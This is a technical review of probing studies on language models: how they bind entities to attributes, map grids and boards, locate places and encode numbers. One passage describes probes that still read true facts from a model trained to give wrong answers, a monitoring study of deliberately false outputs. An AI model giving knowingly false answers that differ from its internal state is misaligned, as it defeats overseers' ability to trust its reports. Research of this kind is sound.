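Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used two pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving the right item:

- The **positional** mechanism finds the place of the relevant pair in the list and retrieves the item at that place.
- The **lexical** mechanism uses the name in the question to retrieve whatever the text pairs with it.
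- The **reflexive** mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

These models need the reflexive mechanism because they process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because the model has not reached that word yet. The model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking up "tea" in what it stored at "Tim", so an earlier step has to produce a pointer to the name.

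All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired prompts like these:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They took the activation at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the run on the original prompt. If the activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie".

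With 20 pairs, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted were items close to the indicated position, so the positional signal seems to become blurred. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score that the model gives to item $i$ as

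$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the three mechanisms indicate. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, while the other two terms each raise the score of a single item. For Gemma-2-2B, this formula matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all items as equally likely.

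Each mechanism should produce a different kind of error. A blurred position should produce a neighbour's item. In a list of 20, a randomly chosen wrong item is next to the right one only about 10% of the time, so a much higher rate of neighbours would point to the positional mechanism. A lexical failure should produce the item of someone whose name the model has confused with the one in the question, wherever that person is in the list. A wrong pointer could lead to any item in the text, but should not lead to one outside it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied in a pointer to "cod", which did not occur in the original prompt, the model did not answer "cod".

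These predictions still need testing on ordinary mistakes. The experiments deliberately put the mechanisms in conflict, which shows what each one contributes but not how often each one fails without intervention. A study of ordinary errors would have to record how far each wrong answer is from the right item and which name it belongs to.

### Reading out whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that detects both the attributes a model represents and the entity it links each one to. They tested it on texts about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

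1. **Find the parts.** At every token, four linear probes look for a name, a country, a food or an occupation. Each possible value has its own direction in the activations, and the probe outputs the value with the highest score, or nothing if all the scores are below a threshold.
2. **Compare the marks.** For each country, food and occupation it has found, the method calculates a binding similarity with every name.
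3. **Form propositions.** It joins each value to the name with the highest similarity and outputs, for example, "Carol lives in Italy".

The similarity in the second step should depend only on the marks and ignore the content. To find the relevant directions, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the marks in a two-pair text, which left the model guessing between two countries. They then pushed the activations for a name in a direction $x$ and those for a country in a direction $y$, and measured the probability $F(x, y)$ that the model gave the right answer. If $x$ and $y$ match as marks, the probability rises above 50%. The matrix of second derivatives, $H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$, summarises which directions match. Its 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap pairs, and the similarity between two activations is

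$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

where $U$ contains those directions and $S$ their strengths.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes for the parts of propositions on simple template sentences and tested them on three kinds of text: the same templates, short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and Spanish translations of the stories. Every text contains six true propositions. Exact match requires the output to contain those six and no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct propositions in the output by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the true set combined. If the method swaps the two people's countries and gets everything else right, four of the eight distinct propositions are correct, and the index is 0.5. If it leaves out one country and gets everything else right, the index is 5/6, or 0.83.

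| | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propositional probes, exact match | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Propositional probes, Jaccard index | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model, exact match | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Asking the model, Jaccard index | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Both names found | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| Both countries found | 99% | 92% | 88% |
| Both occupations found | 100% | 88% | 74% |
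| Both foods found | 100% | 85% | 58% |

The model was Tulu-2-13B. For the Spanish texts, the probes had the same Jaccard index as the model's own answers but a much lower exact-match score, so their errors were spread over more texts.

Feng and colleagues also replaced the 50 directions with random ones. Exact match fell to zero, but the Jaccard index for the templates was still 0.33. A method that found every part but joined them at random, or assigned them all to one person, would be expected to score about the same, so an index of 0.33 can occur even when the binding is useless.

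### Correct parts, wrong pairs

The table does not give the share of texts in which the method found all the parts but joined them wrongly, but its scores imply a minimum. For the stories, the four kinds of parts have error rates of 1%, 8%, 12% and 15%. Even if no two of these errors fell on the same story, 64% of the stories would have all their parts right. Only 55% had all their propositions right, so at least about 9% of the stories had the right parts joined wrongly. If the errors on the parts were independent, the share would be about 13%. The published standard errors are one or two points for each score, so the 9% is approximate. For the Spanish texts, the minimum is zero, because errors on the parts could explain every failure.

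A method can join a fact to the wrong entity without swapping facts between two entities. For example, if a story mentions apples twice and the method joins one mention to Carol and the other to Samuel, it outputs one true proposition and one false one.

Another test in the same paper comes closer to a direct count. Feng and colleagues used texts that name two people and then give their countries in reverse order, such as "Anna and Ben are friends. The latter lives in Spain, the former in Italy." Exact match was 44%, compared with 25% for joining names and countries at random and 0% for joining them by order alone. In 78% of the failures, the method gave both countries to the same person, which makes one proposition true and the other false. So about 44% of all the texts (78% of the 56% that failed) were exactly half right, and at most 12% could have been complete swaps.

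When Feng and colleagues required each country to be matched with a different person, exact match rose to 76%. Many of the half-right cases therefore came from the rule for turning similarities into pairs, and the activations contained enough information to avoid them. The similarity seems to reflect order as well as meaning. For texts with three people, it didn't clearly separate the second from the third, which limits the present method.

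The probes were much more robust than the model's answers when something other than the facts influenced those answers. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", exact match for the model's answers about the stories fell from 93% to 4%, while the probes stayed at 55%. Those answers are hardly mistakes, since the model was following an instruction. A more relevant test used a model that Feng and colleagues had trained to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers had a Jaccard index of zero, but the probes had 0.68, down from 0.78 before the training, so many of the correct pairs were still readable.

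### Wrong answers with a readable pairing

This can also happen without special training. In *Legible Failures*, a September 2026 preprint, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari measured how often the correct noun-action pairing is readable when a model gives a wrong answer. They tested 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each trial lists eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every trial, so the model can't know the answer from training.

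For each run, Ravulapalli and colleagues divided 600 trials into three parts. They trained linear probes on the first part and used the second to choose the best layer. They then retrained the chosen probe on both parts and tested it on the remaining 200 trials. The probe takes the activation at the last token of the question as input and predicts one of 25 action words. They compared it with a baseline of one in eight (0.125), which is stricter than one in 25, because only eight of the action words occur in the prompt.

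Two models made too few mistakes to measure. For the other 14, the probe's accuracy on wrongly answered trials averaged about 32%, which is 19.6 percentage points above the baseline (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). Accuracy ranged from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B. If the probe read the pairing perfectly in some failures and guessed among the eight words in the rest, the pairing was readable in about 22% of failures. The true pattern may be less clear-cut, and Ravulapalli and colleagues stress that the average doesn't show that the pairing was readable in any particular failure.

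A probe might also succeed by finding which words are in the list, or which came last. To test this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe that did not use the question would be right one time in eight. Accuracy averaged 0.371 above that baseline, and 15 of the 16 models beat the baseline, so the probes read something specific to the question. However, this control is not limited to wrong answers, and the highest-scoring models rarely fail, so it is good evidence about the probes in general but weaker evidence about the failures.

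Two results suggest that linear probes can read an original pairing more easily than an updated one. When a later instruction replaced a noun's action word with another, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's failures was close to the baseline. Similarly, in Alchemy, the probe on BART did much worse once the instructions had changed a beaker's contents.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues next used the probe to correct the model. When the probe and the model disagreed, they added to the activation a vector pointing from the average for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. They did not use the correct label. These trials had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like text before the question. The table shows results for five of the eight models they tested.

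| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Repaired with a random vector | Repaired with the correct label | Right answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
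| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

Accuracy rose for all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 28). The random vectors had the same length, so the direction caused the gain. The steering used no label, so the information that corrected these answers must have come from the model's own activations.

The column for the correct label shows how much the layer controls the output. In Pythia-1.4B, a push towards the correct answer repaired 94% of the failures, so this layer strongly controls the output whether or not the model had encoded the right pairing. In DeepSeek-Coder, the same push repaired only 18%, and no probe could have done much better at that layer. The success of steering therefore depends on both the probe's accuracy and the layer's control over the answer, and it does not identify the step at which the model lost the correct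 pairing. Steering also turned 36% of the right answers into wrong ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is not in the table.

A second implementation, with the layer fixed in advance, repaired 25% to 59% of failures in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Even the correct label repaired no more than 38% of failures in the non-Pythia models.

### Procedural hallucinations

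In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it answers. They use the term "procedural hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer is determined by the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns a word to KEY1 and then a different word to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment, and the model must give the word for KEY1. In the other, the prompt gives the same key several values in turn, and the model must give the first.

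Karim and colleagues divide the errors into two kinds. In a gating error, the model outputs something, such as punctuation, that isn't one of the roughly 50 candidate words. In a binding error, it outputs the wrong candidate. Binding errors were the majority in most of the difficult conditions. For these errors, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B to predict the correct word.

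| Task | Filler, in tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on binding errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of about 2%, which is a weaker test than the one in *Legible Failures*. With only two assigned words in the prompt, a probe that could identify those words but not match them to their keys would be right half the time. It could do even better on errors alone, because it could rule out the word the model chose. The proper baseline also depends on how many of the other candidates occur in the filler. The 73.9% is probably good evidence that the pairing was readable, but the 12.4% might reflect only which words the prompt contained. Asking about KEY2 with the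 same text, as in the changed-query control, would help show whether it does.

They also repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler. In the two-key task with 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can therefore do the task when the assignment is close to the question, but this result can't show that the original assignment was still in the activations, because the repetitions supply the answer again. For Llama-3.2-3B, repetition made almost no difference in the first-value task with 2,048 tokens, where the model had mostly stopped producing candidate words.

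In both studies, the probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Propositional probes instead read the pairs at the words that state them. Using both kinds of probe on the same wrong answers would divide the failures further. If the pair is right at the words that state it but unreadable at the end of the prompt, the model probably failed to retrieve it. If the pair is already wrong at those words, the binding error occurred before the question was asked.

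## Right object, wrong location

Identity is usually right or wrong, while a location can be off by a little or a lot. A location also needs a frame of reference. Suppose a network represents a robot and a red cube, each one metre east of its true position. Both map positions are wrong, but the cube's position relative to the robot is right, so the robot can still reach it. Scoring map positions would give two errors, and scoring relative positions would give none.

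Researchers can probe for location by decoding what is in each place or by decoding an object's coordinates. The first method turns a question about location into many questions about identity, which changes how much an error affects the score.

### One cell off, or eight

In a 5 by 5 grid, the goal is in the top left corner and the other 24 cells are open. A probe labels every cell, and the table gives scores for four wrong maps. Distance is Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between the true cell and the decoded cell.

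| Decoded map | Wrong cells | Cell accuracy | Distance | Within one cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal one cell to the right | 2 | 92% | 1 | yes |
| Goal in the opposite corner | 2 | 92% | 8 | no |
| Goal in the right cell and in both its neighbours | 2 | 92% | 0 or 1 | yes |
| No goal anywhere | 1 | 96% | undefined | no |

Putting the goal in the wrong cell always produces two errors, one in the cell where it belongs and one in the cell where it was put. Cell accuracy is therefore the same however far the goal is from its correct cell, and a map with no goal scores higher because it has only one error. Labelling the goal as a wall also produces only one error, so cell-by-cell scoring penalises the right object in the wrong place twice as heavily as the wrong object in the right place.

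A distance score separates the first two maps, but it needs an extra rule for maps with no goal or several. A tolerance is simpler. It counts a location as right if it is within a set distance of the true one, but it treats a miss of two cells like a miss of eight and raises the score of random guesses. If the goal is in the middle of this grid, a random guess is exactly right 4% of the time and within one cell 20% of the time. Walls complicate both scores, because neighbouring cells can be on opposite sides of a wall and many steps apart. The length of the shortest path is a better measure of distance for an agent that has to walk.

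### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both cell scores and distances in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it steered an agent through square grids 7 to 15 cells wide, some open and others full mazes. Each prompt contained the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, so the model did not have to remember or infer anything about the map.

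The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning. They gave the probe an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and trained it to label that cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. A nonlinear probe labeled about 70% of cells correctly and scored highest on 11 by 11 grids, at 75.7%. A linear probe scored 39.1% on those grids.

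A score of 70% means that three cells in ten are wrong, but it doesn't show where the mistakes are or whether they include the agent and the goal, which occupy only 2 of the 121 cells in an 11 by 11 grid. A map could omit both and still score 98%. The 70% is also hard to judge without a baseline. In a grid with walls only around its edge, a rule that ignores the activation and always outputs that layout would be right for 119 of the 121 cells.

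The scores for each label are more informative. Recall, the share of a label's true cells that the probe labelled correctly, was 83% to 99% for the goal and 72% to 100% for the agent, depending on the size of the grid. Precision for the goal, the share of cells labelled "goal" that were the goal, was low because the probe gave the same label to neighbouring cells. Recall was lower for walls than for the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model has a coarse map, which preserves roughly where the agent and the goal are but represents the walls in less detail.

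Some of the blur may come from the probe's training. Goal cells are rare, so the researchers repeated examples of the rarer labels until all labels were equally common. Suppose a grid has one goal and 79 open cells. Balancing these two labels multiplies the odds of "goal" by 79, so the probe will assign that label to any cell with more than about a 1% chance of being the goal. If the activation narrows the goal down to five neighbouring cells, all equally likely, this probe will label all five as the goal. A probe trained on the natural frequencies would label all five as open from the same activation, since each has only a 20% chance of being the goal.

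Results from other probes also suggest that the blur depends partly on the method. When Arghal and colleagues trained a separate probe for each grid size, precision for the agent and the goal was higher at every size, but recall was much lower on grids of 11 by 11 and larger.

The predicted location of the goal was the cell with the highest probability of containing it, and the agent's location was predicted the same way. The share of exact hits fell steadily as the grids grew, partly because a 15 by 15 grid has 225 cells and a 7 by 7 grid has only 49. The average Manhattan distance from the true cell stayed below 2 even on the largest grids. If the goal were equally likely to be anywhere, always choosing the centre of such a grid would miss by about 7 on average. The distances show that the model still represents the goal's approximate location on large grids, although exact hits alone would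 suggest that it does not.

The frame of reference also seems to matter. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. But the average error of a nonlinear probe for the number of steps from the agent to the goal also fell, from 3.16 steps to 2.67. The probe explained slightly less of the variation between grids, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Still, information about the route did not degrade the way information about individual cells did.

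Arghal and colleagues also tested whether errors in the decoded map could explain the agent's bad moves, by working out the best moves on both the true grid and the decoded one. Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded grid. For full mazes, the figure was 37%. A bad move can fit a wrong map by coincidence, especially on open grids, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Moving the decoded goal by the same distance in a random direction would give a baseline for these coincidences. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves fitted the true grid and 82.5% fitted the decoded one.

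The study does not score identity and location separately. Choosing the most probable cell always produces exactly one goal, so identity cannot be wrong. The cell labels allow errors in both identity and location, but the published averages do not distinguish a goal the probe missed entirely from one it put in a neighboring cell.

### Discs on an Othello board

Board games are a harder test because the network is given only a list of moves, not the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict legal moves in Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the player's own. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares and a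 linear probe 20.4%, compared with 47% for always answering "empty".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the gap between the two kinds of probe by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe was right for 99.6% of squares with these labels, compared with 75% with the black and white labels.

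Most of the mistakes in such readings probably assign the wrong owner to a disc in the right place, rather than misplace a disc. Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues could distinguish occupied from empty squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the network's first layer. After that layer, the full reading was right for only 90.9% of squares, so most of its errors must have been about ownership.

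Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned this observation into a baseline. The baseline uses which player placed each disc, and how long ago, but never simulates a flip. It therefore has exact information about where the discs are, but gets the colour right for only 64% of them. Its accuracy over all squares is 80%, higher than the 74% Garg found for a linear probe for black and white. When discs are instead labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the baseline is right for 81% of squares and a linear probe for 99%. This second probe must therefore be reading the effects of flips.

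All these figures are averages over squares. One can use the bounds on joint accuracy to work out what the scores listed by Nanda and colleagues imply for whole boards.

| Probe, at its best layer | Squares right | Whole boards right, at least | Whole boards right, if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, black or white | 75.0% | 0% | almost 0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 98.7% | 17% | 43% |
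| Linear, mine or yours | 99.6% | 74% | 77% |

Nanda and colleagues mainly report accuracy per square, but they also checked whole boards to see whether the network computes the board before the legal moves. They looked for the first layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board. Their chart also has a category for boards that the probe did not read correctly at any layer.

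More recent studies have extended the early results to other models and other kinds of probe. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without labelled examples. *MetaOthello* (2026), which covers several variants of the game, uses 64 independent linear probes, one per square. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) instead uses a probe with separate parts for square and colour:

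$$\mathrm{score}(s,c) = r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c$$

Here $r_s$ is a list of 52 numbers for the square $s$, $f_c$ is a list of two numbers for the colour $c$ (mine, theirs or empty), and $M(h)$ is a table that the probe computes from the activation $h$. All squares share three colour codes, much as all red objects shared weights in one of the shape-colour probes for images. This probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear readings of each square. If it reads boards as well as the separate readings do, that is evidence that the network encodes a disc's owner similarly on every square.

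### What one wrong square costs

How an error in one square affects the predicted moves depends on the square. Suppose four squares in a row are empty, theirs, theirs and mine. The player can move to the empty square and flip the two discs in between. If the network represents the third square as "mine", the move is still legal. If it represents the fourth as "theirs", no disc closes the line, and the row no longer makes the move legal.

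Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 test cases in which one disc changed colour. Scored against the legal moves on the changed board, the network's original predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors, so getting one disc wrong can matter a good deal. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin gives an example where an error matters on one square but not on another. Changing the representation of the corner square A1 from white to black should have had no effect on the legal moves. But the change also turned the diagonal neighbour B2 black, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which should have remained a legal move.

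In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello models to output the board. They recorded how often every square was right and how often the output board had the correct set of legal moves. Even when the board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models often recover just enough of the board to work out the next moves. If so, accuracy on the moves would overestimate how well these models recover the board, and exact match would underestimate how useful their boards are. Because fine-tuning changed the models' weights, neither score measures what a probe could read from the original activations.

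*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) also trains networks to output the position in a chess game. An answer counts as right only if all 75 labels are correct, 64 for the squares and 11 for details such as castling rights. On games between people, results largely stopped improving at about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, clear differences between types of network remained up to the largest size tested, about 43 million. Human games contain many familiar positions, so a network can get a whole board right without reliably tracking every move.

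Most squares on a chessboard are empty late in the game, which inflates per-square accuracy. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that board probes are biased towards empty squares. It therefore also reports piece accuracy, which covers only squares that contain a piece or that the probe predicts contain one. Empty squares are fairly easy to read even from an untrained network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), probes on untrained networks had F1 scores of about 0.82 for empty squares and 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces.

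The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose four pieces are left on the board, one of them a knight.

| Reading | Accuracy over all squares | Piece accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every square empty | 93.8% | 0% |
| Knight on the wrong square | 96.9% | 60% |
| Knight read as a bishop | 98.4% | 75% |

Piece accuracy removes the reward for answering "empty", but it still counts a misplaced knight as two errors and ignores how far the knight is from its true square. It also can't distinguish a misplaced piece from a missed piece and an invented one. None of the board scores above counts mixed cases. To do that, a researcher would have to match the pieces in each reading with those on the true board, then record whether each one had the right type and the right square.

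### Place names on a map

Probing for an object's coordinates avoids counting a misplaced object twice. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that the Llama-2 language models represent where places are. They trained linear probes to predict a place's coordinates from the activations for its name. The usual score for such a probe is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the true coordinates. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average location scores 0.

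Garg tested how much of this success the spelling of the names could explain, since a name like "Iowa's Dallas County" contains the state. A baseline using only short letter sequences reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so they captured much that spelling does not reveal. For New York City, the baseline reached 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), while the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Boroughs or numbers in the names could account for these scores, so they are not evidence of an internal street map.

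$R^2$ also depends on how spread out the places are, so it doesn't show how far off a probe is. The typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the spread of the true coordinates. If places in a world dataset have a spread of 3,000 kilometres in one direction, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.91 is typically off by 900 kilometres in that direction. If places in a city have a spread of 10 kilometres, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.36 is typically off by 8 kilometres. The first probe can separate continents, but it could easily put a town in the wrong country. Researchers should also report errors in kilometres, or the share of places located within a distance that suits the task.

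These scores do not test identity, because the researcher supplies the name and the probe returns only a position. If a probe puts Iowa's Dallas County in Texas, the score does not show whether the model represented the right county in the wrong location or represented the better-known Dallas in its correct location. A second probe, trained on the same activations to identify the state, would help to separate these cases. So would checking whether large errors tend to fall near another place with the same name, as researchers do for colours with the swap model.

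### Boxes around objects

In object detection, a system draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object, and researchers score the name and location separately. The usual measure of location is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box commonly counts as correctly located if this value is at least 0.5. A wrong name with sufficient overlap is a classification error, while the right name with too little overlap is a localisation error. These are the two kinds of mixed case in the four-way outcome table. Detectors can also miss an object, report one where there is none, or report the same object twice. The extra goals in the grid-world maps resemble these duplicates.

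This tolerance grows with the size of the object. A 10-by-10-pixel box placed 4 pixels too far to the right has an overlap of 0.43 with the true box, so it fails. A 40-by-40-pixel box with the same shift has an overlap of 0.82 and passes. This rule is reasonable for pictures, where a few pixels matter less for a large object, but it would be a poor one for a grid in which every object fills one cell.

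A probing study could apply the method to photographs by training one probe to name an object and another to predict its bounding box from the same activations. Khajuria and colleagues trained probes on images but chose the patches using the objects' known positions, so the probes did not have to decode location. Scoring the name and the box together would show how often a network represents the right object in the wrong place, although researchers would still have to choose the cut-off for "wrong".

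## Right quantity type, wrong magnitude

Like a location, a magnitude can be slightly or badly wrong, but how wrong it is also depends on how the number is written. A probe that reads 347 as 947 gets two of the three digits right but is off by 600, while one that reads 399 as 400 gets no digits right but is off by 1. The second reading is much better for ordering chairs, but the first is better for repairing a garbled serial number, because only one digit needs fixing.

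### Five scores for a number

Exact match is the share of numbers that a probe reads exactly right. Digit accuracy is the share of digits that are right, compared place by place. For a true value $x$ and a reading $\hat{x}$, the absolute error is $|\hat{x} - x|$, and the ratio error on a log scale is $|\log_2(\hat{x}/x)|$, which is 1 if the reading is twice or half the true value. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the readings matches the order of the true values, and it is 1 when the two orders are the same.

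| True value | Reading | Digits right | Absolute error | Ratio error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 347 | 947 | 2 of 3 | 600 | 1.45 |
| 399 | 400 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 9,000 | 9,100 | 3 of 4 | 100 | 0.016 |

Exact match treats all four readings as equally wrong. Digit accuracy ignores which digit is wrong, so 348 and 947 score the same as readings of 347. Absolute error ignores how large the miss is relative to the number, and in a dataset with values from one to a million, its average depends almost entirely on the largest values. Ratio error can make a large absolute miss look small. Reading the year 1900 as 1925 is an error of only 1.3%, although it is off by 25 years.

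Rank correlation doesn't detect distortions that preserve order, so a probe that doubles every number gets a perfect score. Because rank correlation is computed over a whole set of readings, it also can't identify any single input as a mixed case.

### Waves and circles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. They found that the model's activations could be broken down into Fourier features, which are waves that repeat at regular intervals as one counts upwards. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every 10 separates the last digits. One that repeats every 520 gives only a rough idea of a number's size. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum.

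Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for a separate code for each digit. Their probes place a digit $t$ on a circle:

$$\mathrm{circle}_{10}(t) = [\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)]$$

One probe predicts the units digit, another the tens digit, and so on. Each takes two weighted sums of the activation and converts the resulting angle into a digit. Levy and Geva trained these probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average across layers, the probes predicted every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed whole numbers on a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

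This comparison favours the digit probes because it uses exact match. Neighbouring positions are 36 degrees apart on the small circle but only 0.18 degrees on the large one. A probe whose readings were spread evenly within 10 of the true value would measure magnitude well but be exactly right only about 5% of the time. The result therefore supports Levy and Geva's conclusion that the single circle is too imprecise for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the activations lack information about size.

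Levy and Geva also changed the digit codes directly. For a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they flipped the activation along the two directions of the tens probe, which should turn the 7 into a 2 and the answer into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close to it in about half. A similar change based on a linear code for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model seems to use the digit codes, though it may also have other sources of information about the number.

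The model's own mistakes had a similar pattern. When Llama added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. With seven numbers, most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that the model represents digits separately. However, forgetting to carry a 1 also changes a sum by exactly 10 or 100, and so can combining a slightly wrong magnitude with the right last digit. By itself, the pattern of wrong answers is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents numbers.

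### What later probes added

The choice of probe strongly affects how accurate a model's representations of numbers appear to be. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) applied four kinds of probe to models' input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Each model has only one embedding per number, so the probes were tested on numbers absent from their training data. A wave-based probe was almost perfect for most models and consistently did better than probes based on a linear value, a logarithmic value or binary digits. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the wave-based probe did badly even though the model made errors in less than 0.4% of additions and subtractions.

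Kadlčík and colleagues also checked how many arithmetic errors involved a number that the probe had misread. The share ranged from 0% to 41% across models and tasks, but it needs to be compared with how often those numbers appear in all the problems. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 could occur in the addition problems, which used numbers from 1 to 499. It appears in about 0.4% of all the addition problems and 4.6% of those the model got wrong. In subtraction, about 0.6% of all the problems and 0.4% of the errors contain one of the misread numbers. Misread numbers are therefore linked to wrong answers in addition, but there is no sign of a link in subtraction.

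Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the wave probes to later layers and ordinary text, where accuracy was usually above 90%. They also tested long numbers, which the models split into pieces of up to three digits. The probe could read the second-to-last piece from the activation at the last piece with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three pieces and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. The probe could therefore read the end of an 18-digit number correctly but miss the digits that matter most for its size. Those digits might still be readable at earlier positions, so the probe's failure to read them isn't necessarily an error in the model.

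A model can contain waves that match the digits even when a linear probe can't read the digits from it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained linear probes to read the last digit, using a score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe scored 85 on a transformer but only at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had a stronger wave with a period of 10. A wave appears if numbers ending in 3 differ *on average* from numbers ending in 4. If numbers with the same ending also vary a lot, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them.

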